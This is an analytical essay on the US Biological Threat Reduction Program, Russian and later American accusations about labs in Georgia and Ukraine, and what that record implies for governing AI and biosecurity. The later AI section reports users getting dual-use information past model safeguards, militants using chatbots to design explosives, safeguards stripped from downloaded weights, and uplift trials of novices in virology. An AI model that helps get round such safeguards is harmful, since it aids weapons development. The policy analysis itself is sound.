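BTRP keeps its country scores private, but the United States never hid the programme itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022) reports that the US embassy in Kyiv described the work on its website, the Pentagon included it in annual budget requests, and Congress discussed it at oversight hearings. Russia nevertheless accused the laboratories of secret weapons work, first in Georgia and then in Ukraine. In 2026 the head of American intelligence, who had made related claims before taking office, accused "powerful people" of covering up the laboratories.

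### The charges against the Lugar Center

In September 2018 Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister living in Russia, released documents he said came from the Lugar Center, a laboratory the United States had built outside Tbilisi. On 4 October Major General Igor Kirillov, who commanded Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, used them to accuse the Pentagon of running a secret weapons programme there. His main evidence was a list of 73 people who had died while taking a hepatitis C drug made by the American company Gilead. He suggested the treatment had been a cover for testing a highly toxic agent on Georgians.

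Georgia was running a national campaign against hepatitis C with drugs donated by Gilead. By then it had treated tens of thousands of people, many with advanced liver disease, so deaths among them would suggest poisoning only if there were more than doctors would expect in patients that ill. The Pentagon and the Georgian government both rejected the accusation.

Georgia then invited other BWC members to visit the Lugar Center. In November 2018 experts from 17 countries spent two days there and reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Russia did not take part. The visit is the best independent evidence about the centre, but the experts came as guests, and a two-day tour could not establish what staff had done there in earlier years.

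Russia kept making the accusation. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's undated fact sheet *Ukraine Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* names the Lugar Center and Kazakhstan's central laboratory as the main targets of Russian claims, including the claim that the agency was killing local people by releasing pathogens on purpose.

### The charges over Ukraine

On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Russian spokesman claimed that Russian forces had uncovered an "emergency cleanup" of a Pentagon-funded military biological programme. A Chinese spokesman soon repeated the charge, according to the American magazine Reason. The Kremlin described a network of more than 30 laboratories working on deadly pathogens under American supervision. *Russian State-Sponsored Amplification of Bio Lab Disinformation Amid War in Ukraine* (2022), an analysis by the commercial intelligence firm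 Recorded Future, traced a coordinated Russian effort to discredit these laboratories before and during the invasion.

Russia's evidence for the cleanup was a set of documents ordering Ukrainian laboratories to destroy their samples. Staff would do this to hide a weapons programme, but they would also do it to stop a shell or a looter from releasing plague, and the World Health Organization reportedly urged Ukraine to destroy samples for that reason. The documents therefore did not help distinguish between the two explanations.

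American officials denied the charge in detail. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told Congress on 10 March that her agencies did not assess that Ukraine was pursuing biological weapons. The next day the UN Security Council met at Russia's request, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the organisation was "not aware" of any such programme. The United States was denying an accusation against itself, and Nakamitsu, though independent, was not reporting the results of an investigation.

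The laboratories may be better evidence. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet, Russia had seized two Ukrainian laboratories that BTRP had upgraded, and the agency knew of no attempt to use them for propaganda. Russian forces also held Kherson, where the United States had paid to build the regional laboratory, from March to November 2022. If any of these sites had made weapons, Russia could have shown it to foreign experts.

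### Two hearings without a verdict

In 2022, Russia used both options that the BWC gives an accuser. Under Article V, members consult one another about a problem. Under Article VI, a member can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate.

At Russia's request, BWC members held a formal consultative meeting in Geneva from late August to 9 September. The only earlier one, in 1997, dealt with Cuba's claim that an American aircraft had dropped crop pests on the island. Russia put a list of questions to the United States and Ukraine and presented captured papers. It also cited an American patent for releasing toxic mosquitoes from the air, and a letter in which a Ukrainian company asked a Turkish drone maker about fitting aerosol equipment. Neither document was strong evidence, because an invention can be patented without being built, and the company's inquiry did not show that anyone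 had an agent to spray.

The United States and Ukraine answered at length, and most governments that spoke did not accept Russia's case. But the meeting worked by consensus, which required Russia's consent. The final report recorded that members had not agreed on an outcome.

In October Russia complained to the Security Council, the first time any country had used Article VI. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the accused United States, to investigate and report within weeks. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if the three Western powers, each of which has a veto, had abstained. The abstaining countries included Albania, Ireland and Norway, so the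 abstentions were not a sign of sympathy for Moscow.

No independent body ever inspected the Ukrainian laboratories to test Russia's charge. That autumn, Nakamitsu told the Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to do so. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but Russia was mainly alleging that Ukraine and the United States were developing them.

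### Why such charges are hard to disprove

The equipment and training used for biological defence closely resemble those needed to prepare an attack. A country that consolidates its pathogens, as BTRP asks, ends up keeping its anthrax and plague in one building. It trains people to handle those agents safely, as an offensive programme would also have to do. Its scientists may sequence a bird flu virus to track an outbreak or to learn what makes the virus dangerous. A US military agency pays for much of this work and has taken copies of the strains from some countries to the United States.

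DisinfoWatch's *Tulsi Gabbard biolab report feeds Russian state anti-Ukraine media narratives* argues that Russian media deliberately merge biological research facilities, American help with laboratory safety, and weapons production. The first two exist in Ukraine, but no public evidence supports the third. Merging them makes the charge persuasive because any true fact about a laboratory can then serve as evidence for the false claim of weapons production.

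The BWC has no inspectors to investigate such accusations, whereas a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site. American governments had twice opposed a verification system for biological weapons, and when the United States needed an impartial body to clear its partners in 2022, none existed. The lack of inspections also protects Russia, whose military laboratories remain closed to outsiders. The State Department assesses that Russia "maintains an offensive biological weapons program".

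An inspection of Ukraine's laboratories might not have ended the argument. Russia would probably have rejected the findings, as it did when international investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun in 2017. The inspection would have been more useful to governments that had no stake in the war, and to Americans who did not trust their own officials.

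### The 2025 proposals to cut threat reduction

The Pentagon's threat reduction work came under pressure at home soon after Donald Trump returned to office. On 20 January 2025 he ordered a review of foreign aid, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended it to threat reduction and other military cooperation with foreign countries. *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes*, Ling's article for Wired, describes a draft working paper in which Hegseth's office asked agencies what would happen if they lost 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their staff, or closed.

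The agencies responded with smaller cuts of their own. They warned that losing 20 per cent of funding would weaken laboratory safety and security programmes worldwide, and that losing 40 per cent would shut down biological surveillance completely. They said that a 60 per cent cut would in effect end US efforts to prevent the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and make a laboratory accident or theft more likely. The agencies had an obvious interest in making the cuts sound dangerous, but the warnings still indicate their priorities, because officials expected surveillance to close well before the whole programme did.

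The programmes at stake (humanitarian aid, security cooperation and threat reduction) together cost about $19 billion a year out of a Pentagon budget of some $850 billion. Ling also reported doubts about whether the Pentagon could legally redirect money that Congress had set aside for particular programmes.

By then, some politicians in Washington were receptive to Russia's accusations. Ling names Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Tulsi Gabbard, the new director of national intelligence, among those who had raised fears about the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's work. Senator Rand Paul had issued subpoenas seeking evidence that the agency had supported dangerous virus research. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Ling that the Russians had been "enormously successful in getting people with power to believe these things". The timing fits her view,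 but the review covered nearly all cooperation abroad, including mine clearance. The accusations therefore cannot explain why the review happened, though they may have left biological threat reduction with fewer defenders.

### The order on gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries governments alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Scientists do it to learn which natural changes to watch for, but critics fear that an altered strain could escape. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to stop funding such dangerous research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also paused such work in the United States until officials had written a new policy.

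The agency that runs BTRP says the programme sponsors no gain-of-function research in Ukraine. If that is also true elsewhere, the order's ban on such research would stop none of its projects. The order could affect BTRP more through a clause that told agencies to end funding for other life-science research in countries without adequate oversight, if the work could reasonably threaten public health or security. BTRP often works in countries because their oversight is weak. Officials could decide that the clause covers a joint study of local anthrax strains, though not the securing of a pathogen collection, which is not research.

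The new policy came out in mid-2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, it replaced earlier oversight rules with a single system based on the possible consequences of a project instead of a short list of pathogens. Researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must identify the riskiest work before the government awards any money.

### Gabbard's release of June 2026

On 13 March 2022, long before she ran American intelligence, Gabbard, by then a former member of Congress, called it an "undeniable" fact that Ukraine had 25 to 30 US-funded laboratories working on dangerous pathogens. She called for a ceasefire around them. She did not say they were making weapons, and she later said she was worried about their security. Russian state television praised her, and Senator Mitt Romney accused her of "treasonous lies".

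On 12 June 2026, shortly before leaving office, Gabbard announced what she called new evidence of American funding for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries. In a press release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), she said officials had knowingly withheld the full story from the public and that some of the laboratories had done gain-of-function research with very little oversight. The accompanying evidence was four slides, which ODNI had cleared for release on 23 April (ODNI 2026). The table compares her claims with the slides and with what was already public.

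| Claim | Support in the slides | Already public |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries | None. Four laboratories appear by name, all in Ukraine | BTRP's support for more than 30 countries, though apparently not the total of 120 |
| Over 40 laboratories in Ukraine | A heading with that number | The Defense Threat Reduction Agency had given 46 laboratories, facilities and diagnostic sites |
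| American money paid for them | Costs of the four, about $9.25 million in total | The programme and its budget |
| They hold dangerous pathogens | A list including anthrax, plague and Ebola, without amounts or locations | That BTRP was securing such collections |
| Some did gain-of-function research | None. One line concerns paying a scientist to study the genome of bird flu and other viruses | The agency's statement that it sponsored none in Ukraine |
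| War put them at risk | Part of an intelligence assessment, mostly blacked out | The Congressional Research Service had reported the same worry in March 2022 |

The most expensive of the four, at about $3.5 million, was the central laboratory at the anti-plague institute in Odesa. The others were a veterinary institute and diagnostic laboratories in the Kherson and Zakarpattia regions. For two of them, ODNI listed the permit to handle pathogens as "in progress" and cited an embassy website. It was thus presenting as declassified evidence information that had once been public. The Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* adds that the State Department had publicly explained the programme in April 2020, on a page that has since gone offline.

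The total of 120 and the wording of the intelligence assessment do seem to be new. Nobody can check the total because ODNI published no list. Hernandez (2026) noted in *Outgoing intel chief says US funded over 120 biolabs* that it was unclear where the other laboratories were or whether they were still operating. It is also unclear whether "funded" means that the United States built a laboratory, renovated it or supplied equipment such as a freezer.

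Gabbard's case is stronger on security and oversight than on secrecy. American officials had feared since the start of the war that Russian troops might damage or capture a pathogen collection. She was also entitled to ask how closely the Pentagon monitors work in buildings it does not own, since BTRP publishes little that would let outsiders judge. According to Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs*, her supporters say that critics had unfairly dismissed such questions as misinformation. They are right about some of the arguments made in 2022. American officials had denied supporting weapons laboratories, and anyone who shortened this to "there are no US-funded biolabs" was wrong.

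Her critics focused on the quality of the evidence. The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme, said that none of the slides came from a finished intelligence product and that one was a draft memo with unresolved comments in the margins. DisinfoWatch points out that the memo's own analysts had warned that a veterinary laboratory in Kharkiv would remain a target of Russian information operations. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine denies biolab claims as Habbard map mislocates Kyiv* (2026) reported that ODNI's map put Kyiv where Odesa is and included a city called "Cherniv", which does not exist. Ukraine's foreign and health ministries denied the allegations.

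Some of the criticism is wrong or poorly supported. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, wrote that the evidence did not mention American funding, but one slide lists what the United States spent on each of the four laboratories. He was right that the evidence did not mention gain-of-function research. The Pandora Report said that the last two slides came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing, but it relied on a social media post by the activist Laura Loomer for this claim. The newsletter was not a neutral observer, because Gregory Koblentz, who leads the programme behind it, had co-written a 2023 article defending Ukraine's laboratories.

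Even with these corrections, the critics have the better case. The slides show that the United States paid for laboratories in Ukraine, which it had long acknowledged, but contain no evidence of the alleged cover-up or gain-of-function research. Russian state media and bot networks spread the announcement. An accusation that had come from a hostile government now appeared to have the support of American intelligence, which will make future American denials easier to dismiss.

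### BTRP in late 2026

BTRP operates under a 2014 law that gathered the Pentagon's authority for Cooperative Threat Reduction into one statute with no expiry date. Removing that authority would take another act of Congress, so neither these arguments nor Gabbard's release changed the programme's legal basis. An administration can still shrink the programme by asking for less money, moving staff or approving fewer projects.

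The programme survived the 2025 review in some form. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025), published that November, still lists a directorate for Cooperative Threat Reduction, whose stated approach is to "eliminate, secure, detect and interdict". According to the report, the agency is adapting the programme to the administration's review of foreign assistance and to a greater emphasis on having allies share the cost. This wording could describe either a small or a large cut.

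Before the review, Congress authorised about $228 million for biological threat reduction in fiscal year 2024, nearly two-thirds of the roughly $351 million for Cooperative Threat Reduction as a whole. This is a useful baseline, but it does not show what BTRP had to spend in late 2026, after two more budgets and a change of administration.

The number of partner countries is also uncertain. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's August 2023 fact sheet, *Biological Threat Reduction Program*, gives more than 30, and Ling reported in 2025 that the agency was working with 35 countries on laboratory safety and security. Because a country can stay on such a list with a single training course a year, the number of active agreements and the money spent under each would be more informative.

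If allies are to pay more, the Global Partnership is the obvious place to arrange it, but it cannot assign costs to its members. Other donors would also have to take on work that the US intelligence chief had described as dangerous and hidden.

### Would publishing scores and inventories have helped?

Publishing more would probably not have stopped Russia's accusations. A Georgian official presented the Lugar Center's strain counts in 2018, the same year Russia accused the centre of weapons work. An inventory covers only what a laboratory has declared, so it cannot disprove an accusation about what the laboratory has hidden. A long list of pathogens may even look like proof to a suspicious reader, and ODNI used one this way in its slide on Ukraine.

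BTRP's country scores would have been even less useful for rebutting a charge of making weapons, because a country could score highly whether its intentions were innocent or hostile. Russian officials could have cited a rise in Ukraine's laboratory score as evidence that the Pentagon was building up its capability.

The scores could have done more to answer Gabbard's complaint about oversight. If the Pentagon had published average scores every year, along with the number of laboratories it supported and what it had paid for at each, members of Congress could have seen whether security was improving, and the total of 120 laboratories would already have been public.

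A public record also makes it easier to answer accusations quickly. The Congressional Research Service published its account of the Ukrainian programme five days after the Russian announcement of 6 March 2022, and could draw on budget documents and an embassy website. When the State Department's explanation of the programme went offline, journalists and foreign governments lost one of the sources they would need to check the next accusation.

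Visits provide evidence that scores and inventories cannot, because outsiders choose what to ask and can compare the answers with what they see. The 2018 visit in Georgia did not persuade Russia, but it gave experts from 17 countries first-hand reason to doubt the accusation. Partner governments could hold such visits regularly, before anyone makes an accusation, and invite critics, including sceptical members of Congress. Visits would be harder to arrange in Ukraine, where a foreign team would work within range of Russian missiles.

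## Applying the record to AI models and AI expertise (2023–2026)

In March 2025, while the Pentagon was reviewing its threat reduction work, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang cited the Nunn–Lugar programme as a precedent for controlling AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that states should keep dangerous AI capabilities from "rogue actors" such as terrorists, much as they have tried to do with the materials for weapons of mass destruction. They fear, among other things, that AI models with a virologist's skills will spread widely and make catastrophic attacks easier.

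Their plan has three parts. Compute security means tracking the advanced chips that AI developers need and keeping them from rogue actors. Information security means protecting research secrets and model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which its developer stores as a file. AI security means building safeguards into models and checking who uses them, so that customers cannot get dangerous help.

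One could object, from the history of biological threat reduction, that AI resembles biology more than plutonium. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. They concede that algorithms and data are intangible, describe openly released weights as "irreversibly proliferated", and cite both the BWC and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The parallels with weapons scientists, codes of conduct and disease surveillance are inferences from the history of threat reduction, not claims from their paper.

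### Chips and model weights

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles plutonium. If a data centre receives 20,000 chips and inspectors find 19,500, then 500 are missing, and whoever took them cannot grow more, as they could with a pathogen. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government that wants to track them has few suppliers to deal with.

Chip controls mainly limit who can train a leading general-purpose model, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips. The controls do even less to limit specialised biology tools. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a fairly small model tuned on detailed genetic data can design new viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California reported using the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to do this. Sixteen of their designs became working viruses that killed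 *E. coli*.

Model weights are more like a pathogen collection, because an inventory would show nothing missing after a theft. An employee could copy the weights and leave the original file intact, just as someone could secretly grow a culture from a stored vial.

Stolen model weights are in some ways worse than a stolen pathogen culture. The copy is exact and can cross the world in hours, and the thief needs suitable hardware but no skill in keeping an organism alive. But a vial fits in a pocket, whereas the weights of a leading model have to leave through a network or on a storage device, and a developer can watch for unusually large transfers. Weights also cannot be collected from nature, as some pathogens can.

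Some developers give up these advantages by publishing their weights for anyone to download. Unlike a pathogen found in soil, a downloaded model works immediately. A user who runs it on private hardware can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the file. The G8's 2002 advice to minimise pathogen stocks therefore has no equivalent for weights that are already public. The nearest thing to securing a collection is deciding whether to publish the weights at all.

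### Securing AI developers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, argues that AI projects "fall far short of state-proof security". It calls for developers to reach a standard that could resist a state's best efforts. A terrorist group would be less able than a state to steal a model, but it could benefit if a state or a criminal gang stole one and the file leaked.

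BTRP improved laboratory security mainly by paying for it, in countries that could not afford containment rooms or alarm systems. Leading AI developers can pay for their own security. They may lack experience with hostile intelligence services, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects people in the US government to have that experience. Developers also compete with one another, so security that slows a developer's researchers puts it at a disadvantage that a grant would not remove.

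Congress or the British Parliament could pass a law requiring AI developers in its own country to admit inspectors, whereas the Pentagon's BTRP could work only where a foreign government agreed. American inspectors would still need an agreement to enter a Chinese company's data centre, and talks on one would probably run into the arguments over reciprocity and trade secrets that helped sink the Trilateral Agreement in the 1990s.

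Better security can also make a programme look more suspicious. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question whether security for AI development might be harmful because it restricts what other countries can see. Biology offers some evidence of this harm. Russia kept accusing the Lugar Center even after foreign experts had visited, and a laboratory closed to visitors would have had even less evidence to offer in its defence.

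### AI researchers are not unpaid weapons scientists

The parallel with AI is weakest for people. A small Western grant could change what an unpaid Biopreparat scientist did next. Leading AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and rival companies compete to hire them. A government grant could not buy their loyalty, and a terrorist group would struggle to outbid their employers. Governments also have no finite list of AI researchers to work through, as they did for Soviet weaponeers. Researchers change employers freely, and many of their methods are already published.

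A few lessons from engaging weapons scientists might still apply. The National Research Council valued regular contact because it could reveal changes in a scientist's intentions, and an AI developer could also benefit from staff who know one another well and feel able to report concerns. Vetting also matters because an insider with authorised access is best placed to copy model weights unnoticed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how companies can vet staff adequately when many employees have international ties. Companies that excluded everyone with such ties would lose much of their workforce. The Soviet programme also showed how secrecy can stop people from learning from each other.

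### Safety frameworks compared with codes of conduct

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will apply to such a model. Like the codes of conduct that BWC members discussed after 2002, these frameworks are voluntary.

Frameworks are more specific than most scientists' codes, and there is evidence that they have affected behaviour. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. No one has shown a comparable effect for a scientists' code. But each company wrote its own thresholds and judged whether its model had reached them, much as BTRP sets the targets for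 its own country scores. Frameworks also don't bind developers that never adopted one, including some that release their models' weights.

### Misuse monitoring compared with disease surveillance

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor accounts for signs of misuse, use software to block suspicious requests, and vet people who want access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The monitoring resembles BTRP's disease reporting network but could give an earlier warning, because a developer might notice someone planning an attack, whereas doctors notice one only after people fall ill.

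The main difficulty is false alarms, which the National Research Council also expected from BTRP's network. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and 100 of them want help with a biological weapon. If the monitoring software flags 95 per cent of those 100 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 95 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. Roughly one flagged user in 1,050 would be dangerous, and investigators would have to distinguish the dangerous users from students, vaccine researchers and novelists. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity at Google DeepMind, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine.

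Vetting users reduces the number of false alarms. If a developer offers its most sensitive biological help only to 10,000 people whose identity and employer it has checked, the same software would flag about ten harmless users. Moving pathogens into one store limits access in a similar way, and neither measure protects well against a trusted insider. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have passed such a check.

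Two findings suggest that current safeguards on AI models miss a good deal. In July 2026 University of Cambridge researchers reported that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used several AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for purposes that included designing explosives. The developers of all three prohibit terrorist use. The study concerned conventional weapons, so it is evidence that militants seek such help but not that AI would have helped them with biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 89.6 per cent of volunteers in an experiment said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from AI models despite the safeguards.

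Monitoring also covers only models that run on the developer's own computers. It misses a group using downloaded weights, just as disease surveillance misses an outbreak in a country that sends no reports.

### What experiments can show about AI and know-how

Thefts and attacks are too rare to show whether BTRP has reduced them. Researchers can more easily study whether AI helps people acquire weapons skills, because they can give AI to only some volunteers and compare how everyone does on harmless tasks. Specialists call the difference "uplift", and it bears on the older dispute about tacit knowledge. If AI could replace even part of the tutoring that Soviet virologists needed to learn weapons work, a group would not have to recruit the tutor, and one model could help any number of groups at once.

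AI models already do better than most specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, a skill that supposedly takes years at the bench to learn. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent, and the latest models in early 2026 scored between 55 and 61 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

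There is also strong evidence that novices can use this ability on a computer. Zhang compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and they scored 28 per cent on the virology test. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

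These tasks are all done on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a physical laboratory. It reports a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The virus was harmless, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The developers' safety filters were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

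The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. The table sets the results against what people expected beforehand.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks: average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks: result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Growing cells: result | 55.3% | 68.8% |
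| Growing cells: result among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the companion survey that produced the forecasts. It covered 30 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents overestimated how well both groups would do, and expected AI to more than double the success rate. This is another reason to distrust expert opinion on how easy weapons work is, and here the respondents erred towards alarm.

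The trial does not rule out an effect of AI. With only nine successes in total, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it by a factor of 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded in growing cells did so about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it fairly summarises the overall pattern.

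### What held the novices back

Some of the findings support Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written instructions do not convey laboratory skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle cells. The AI group lost confidence in the models between the second and eighth weeks, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

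However, more than half of the people who had only the internet learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to require skills normally passed from mentor to student. Besides lacking skill, the AI group received bad advice. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and reached a similar conclusion, according to a digest by Homeland Security News Wire.

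More accurate models could help novices a great deal if those in the trial failed because the answers were wrong, but only a little if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill. The trial could not separate these explanations. It had no third group working beside an experienced biologist, which would have shown how much a human tutor adds and so tested Ouagrham-Gormley's central claim.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did each step separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and would have better models than those of mid-2025. Automation could also help an attacker. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test that major AI companies use, found that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks combining biology with software.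 In a real laboratory, a robot successfully joined pieces of DNA by following instructions that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran. A person who can direct a robot needs less manual skill, but they need access to one.

There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Luca Righetti, another senior author on the Active Site trial, recommends running a new trial every six months. He thinks the main constraint is a shortage of people able to run such trials, not money. He also wants trials with trained biologists, who are fewer than novices but much closer to being able to cause harm. Regular trials would give policymakers better evidence than the designers of the 1990s grant programmes had, though Righetti cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

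### How developers judge their own models

Developers cannot wait six months for a trial, because they release new models more often than that. They rely mainly on written tests and shorter studies, and publish the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model. In 2025 the companies could not rule out that their models would give novices serious help. That is a much lower bar than showing that a model provides such help, and a company can reasonably act on that uncertainty even though the laboratory trial found no clear effect.

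Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a study in which people with doctorates in biology planned work on a dangerous biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The study had only 33 participants, and a written plan is easier to produce than a laboratory result. Still, compared with the Active Site trial, it suggests that AI already helps trained people more than novices. This is what one would expect from Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, since trained people can recognise a wrong answer.

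System cards are more open than BTRP, which publishes none of its country scores. An outsider can see what a developer measured and disagree with its conclusion. But the developer still chooses and grades the tests, and it has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Developers also have good reason to keep the most sensitive questions secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole assessment.

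Predictions about the near future go well beyond the evidence. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times in September 2026 that he expected a "Mythos moment for AI and Bio", comparing it to the alarm over the Mythos model's hacking abilities, and that he thought a societal-scale bioweapon incident was possible within a year. The forecasters' record on the Active Site trial is a reason to treat such predictions cautiously, but newer models lack some of the weaknesses that held back the trial's participants.

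### What governments have done

American policy on AI and biology has changed with each administration, but the two most recent have both sought to screen orders for synthetic DNA. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required agencies to assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons and to develop a screening system. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but his May 2025 order on gain-of-function research also called for revised screening rules. The government imposed new rules in late 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a *Science* report summarised by Homeland Security News Wire.

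Screening is one of the precedents Hendrycks and colleagues cite, and it is probably the most useful one for biology. A model can produce a design or instructions, but an attacker still has to obtain physical material. Companies that make DNA can check who is ordering it and whether it matches a known pathogen, whatever AI model the customer used, including one with public weights. The check is weaker against a new design that doesn't resemble known pathogens, and it doesn't help if the customer orders from a foreign supplier that doesn't screen. RAND therefore recommends several layers of protection, combining limits on access to AI, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and a capacity to deter and respond to attacks.

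In August 2026 the White House reportedly told senior officials in several agencies to examine how to counter biological threats that AI makes possible. The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, which mentions the directive, argues that the institutions working on health, security and technology developed separately and have trouble cooperating. The Global Partnership's African projects have had the same problem.

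Britain made the most visible new funding commitment in October 2026, when it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share consists of computing power, credits for using their models, access to advanced models and technical support, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which carries the government's description. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports a further £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests leading models.

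Unlike Nunn–Lugar funding, most of the British biosecurity money pays for resilience, which helps against natural outbreaks as well as attacks and does not depend on knowing who the attackers are. It will do little to stop someone from obtaining a model or a pathogen. The companies also have a new role. Threat reduction contractors worked for the government that paid them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are supplying a laboratory that deals partly with risks from their own products. The government says the laboratory will be an independent nonprofit, but its independence will be easier to judge once it publishes findings unfavorable to the companies.

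The Global Partnership has moved more slowly. Its members added emerging technologies to their principles in 2025 and adopted a plan that covers AI, but no title in its website's public list of biological documents up to February 2026 mentions AI. The closest entries are World Health Organization newsletters and a Canadian-supported 2023 report on emerging technologies. Titles are a rough guide to what officials discuss, and members may be working on AI in private meetings. The Partnership is good at funding work in countries that lack money, but the leading AI developers are in countries that don't need its help. It would be better placed to help Kenya or the Philippines screen DNA orders than to influence an AI company in San Francisco.

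At the United Nations in September 2025, Trump said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. The United States had previously opposed a verification system twice. Software could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme more quickly than analysts can. But the purpose of dual-use equipment is hard to determine even on site, and a system without access to laboratories would have less evidence.

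Controls on the data used to train biological models are at an early stage. Biden's order commissioned a study of the risks of training AI on pathogen data that the government owns or funds. The team behind Evo 2 voluntarily left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This omission makes the model less useful for designing a human virus, but if a model's weights are public, anyone with the missing data can train it further. Much of that data is already public, so controls would work best on new results, such as experiments that show which mutations make a virus spread more easily.

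In 2007 the National Research Council advised publishing the genetic sequences of strains instead of shipping live cultures. But each published sequence is now also potential training data for AI models, and a partner government that wants to limit that risk would have to give up some of the openness that helps it answer accusations.
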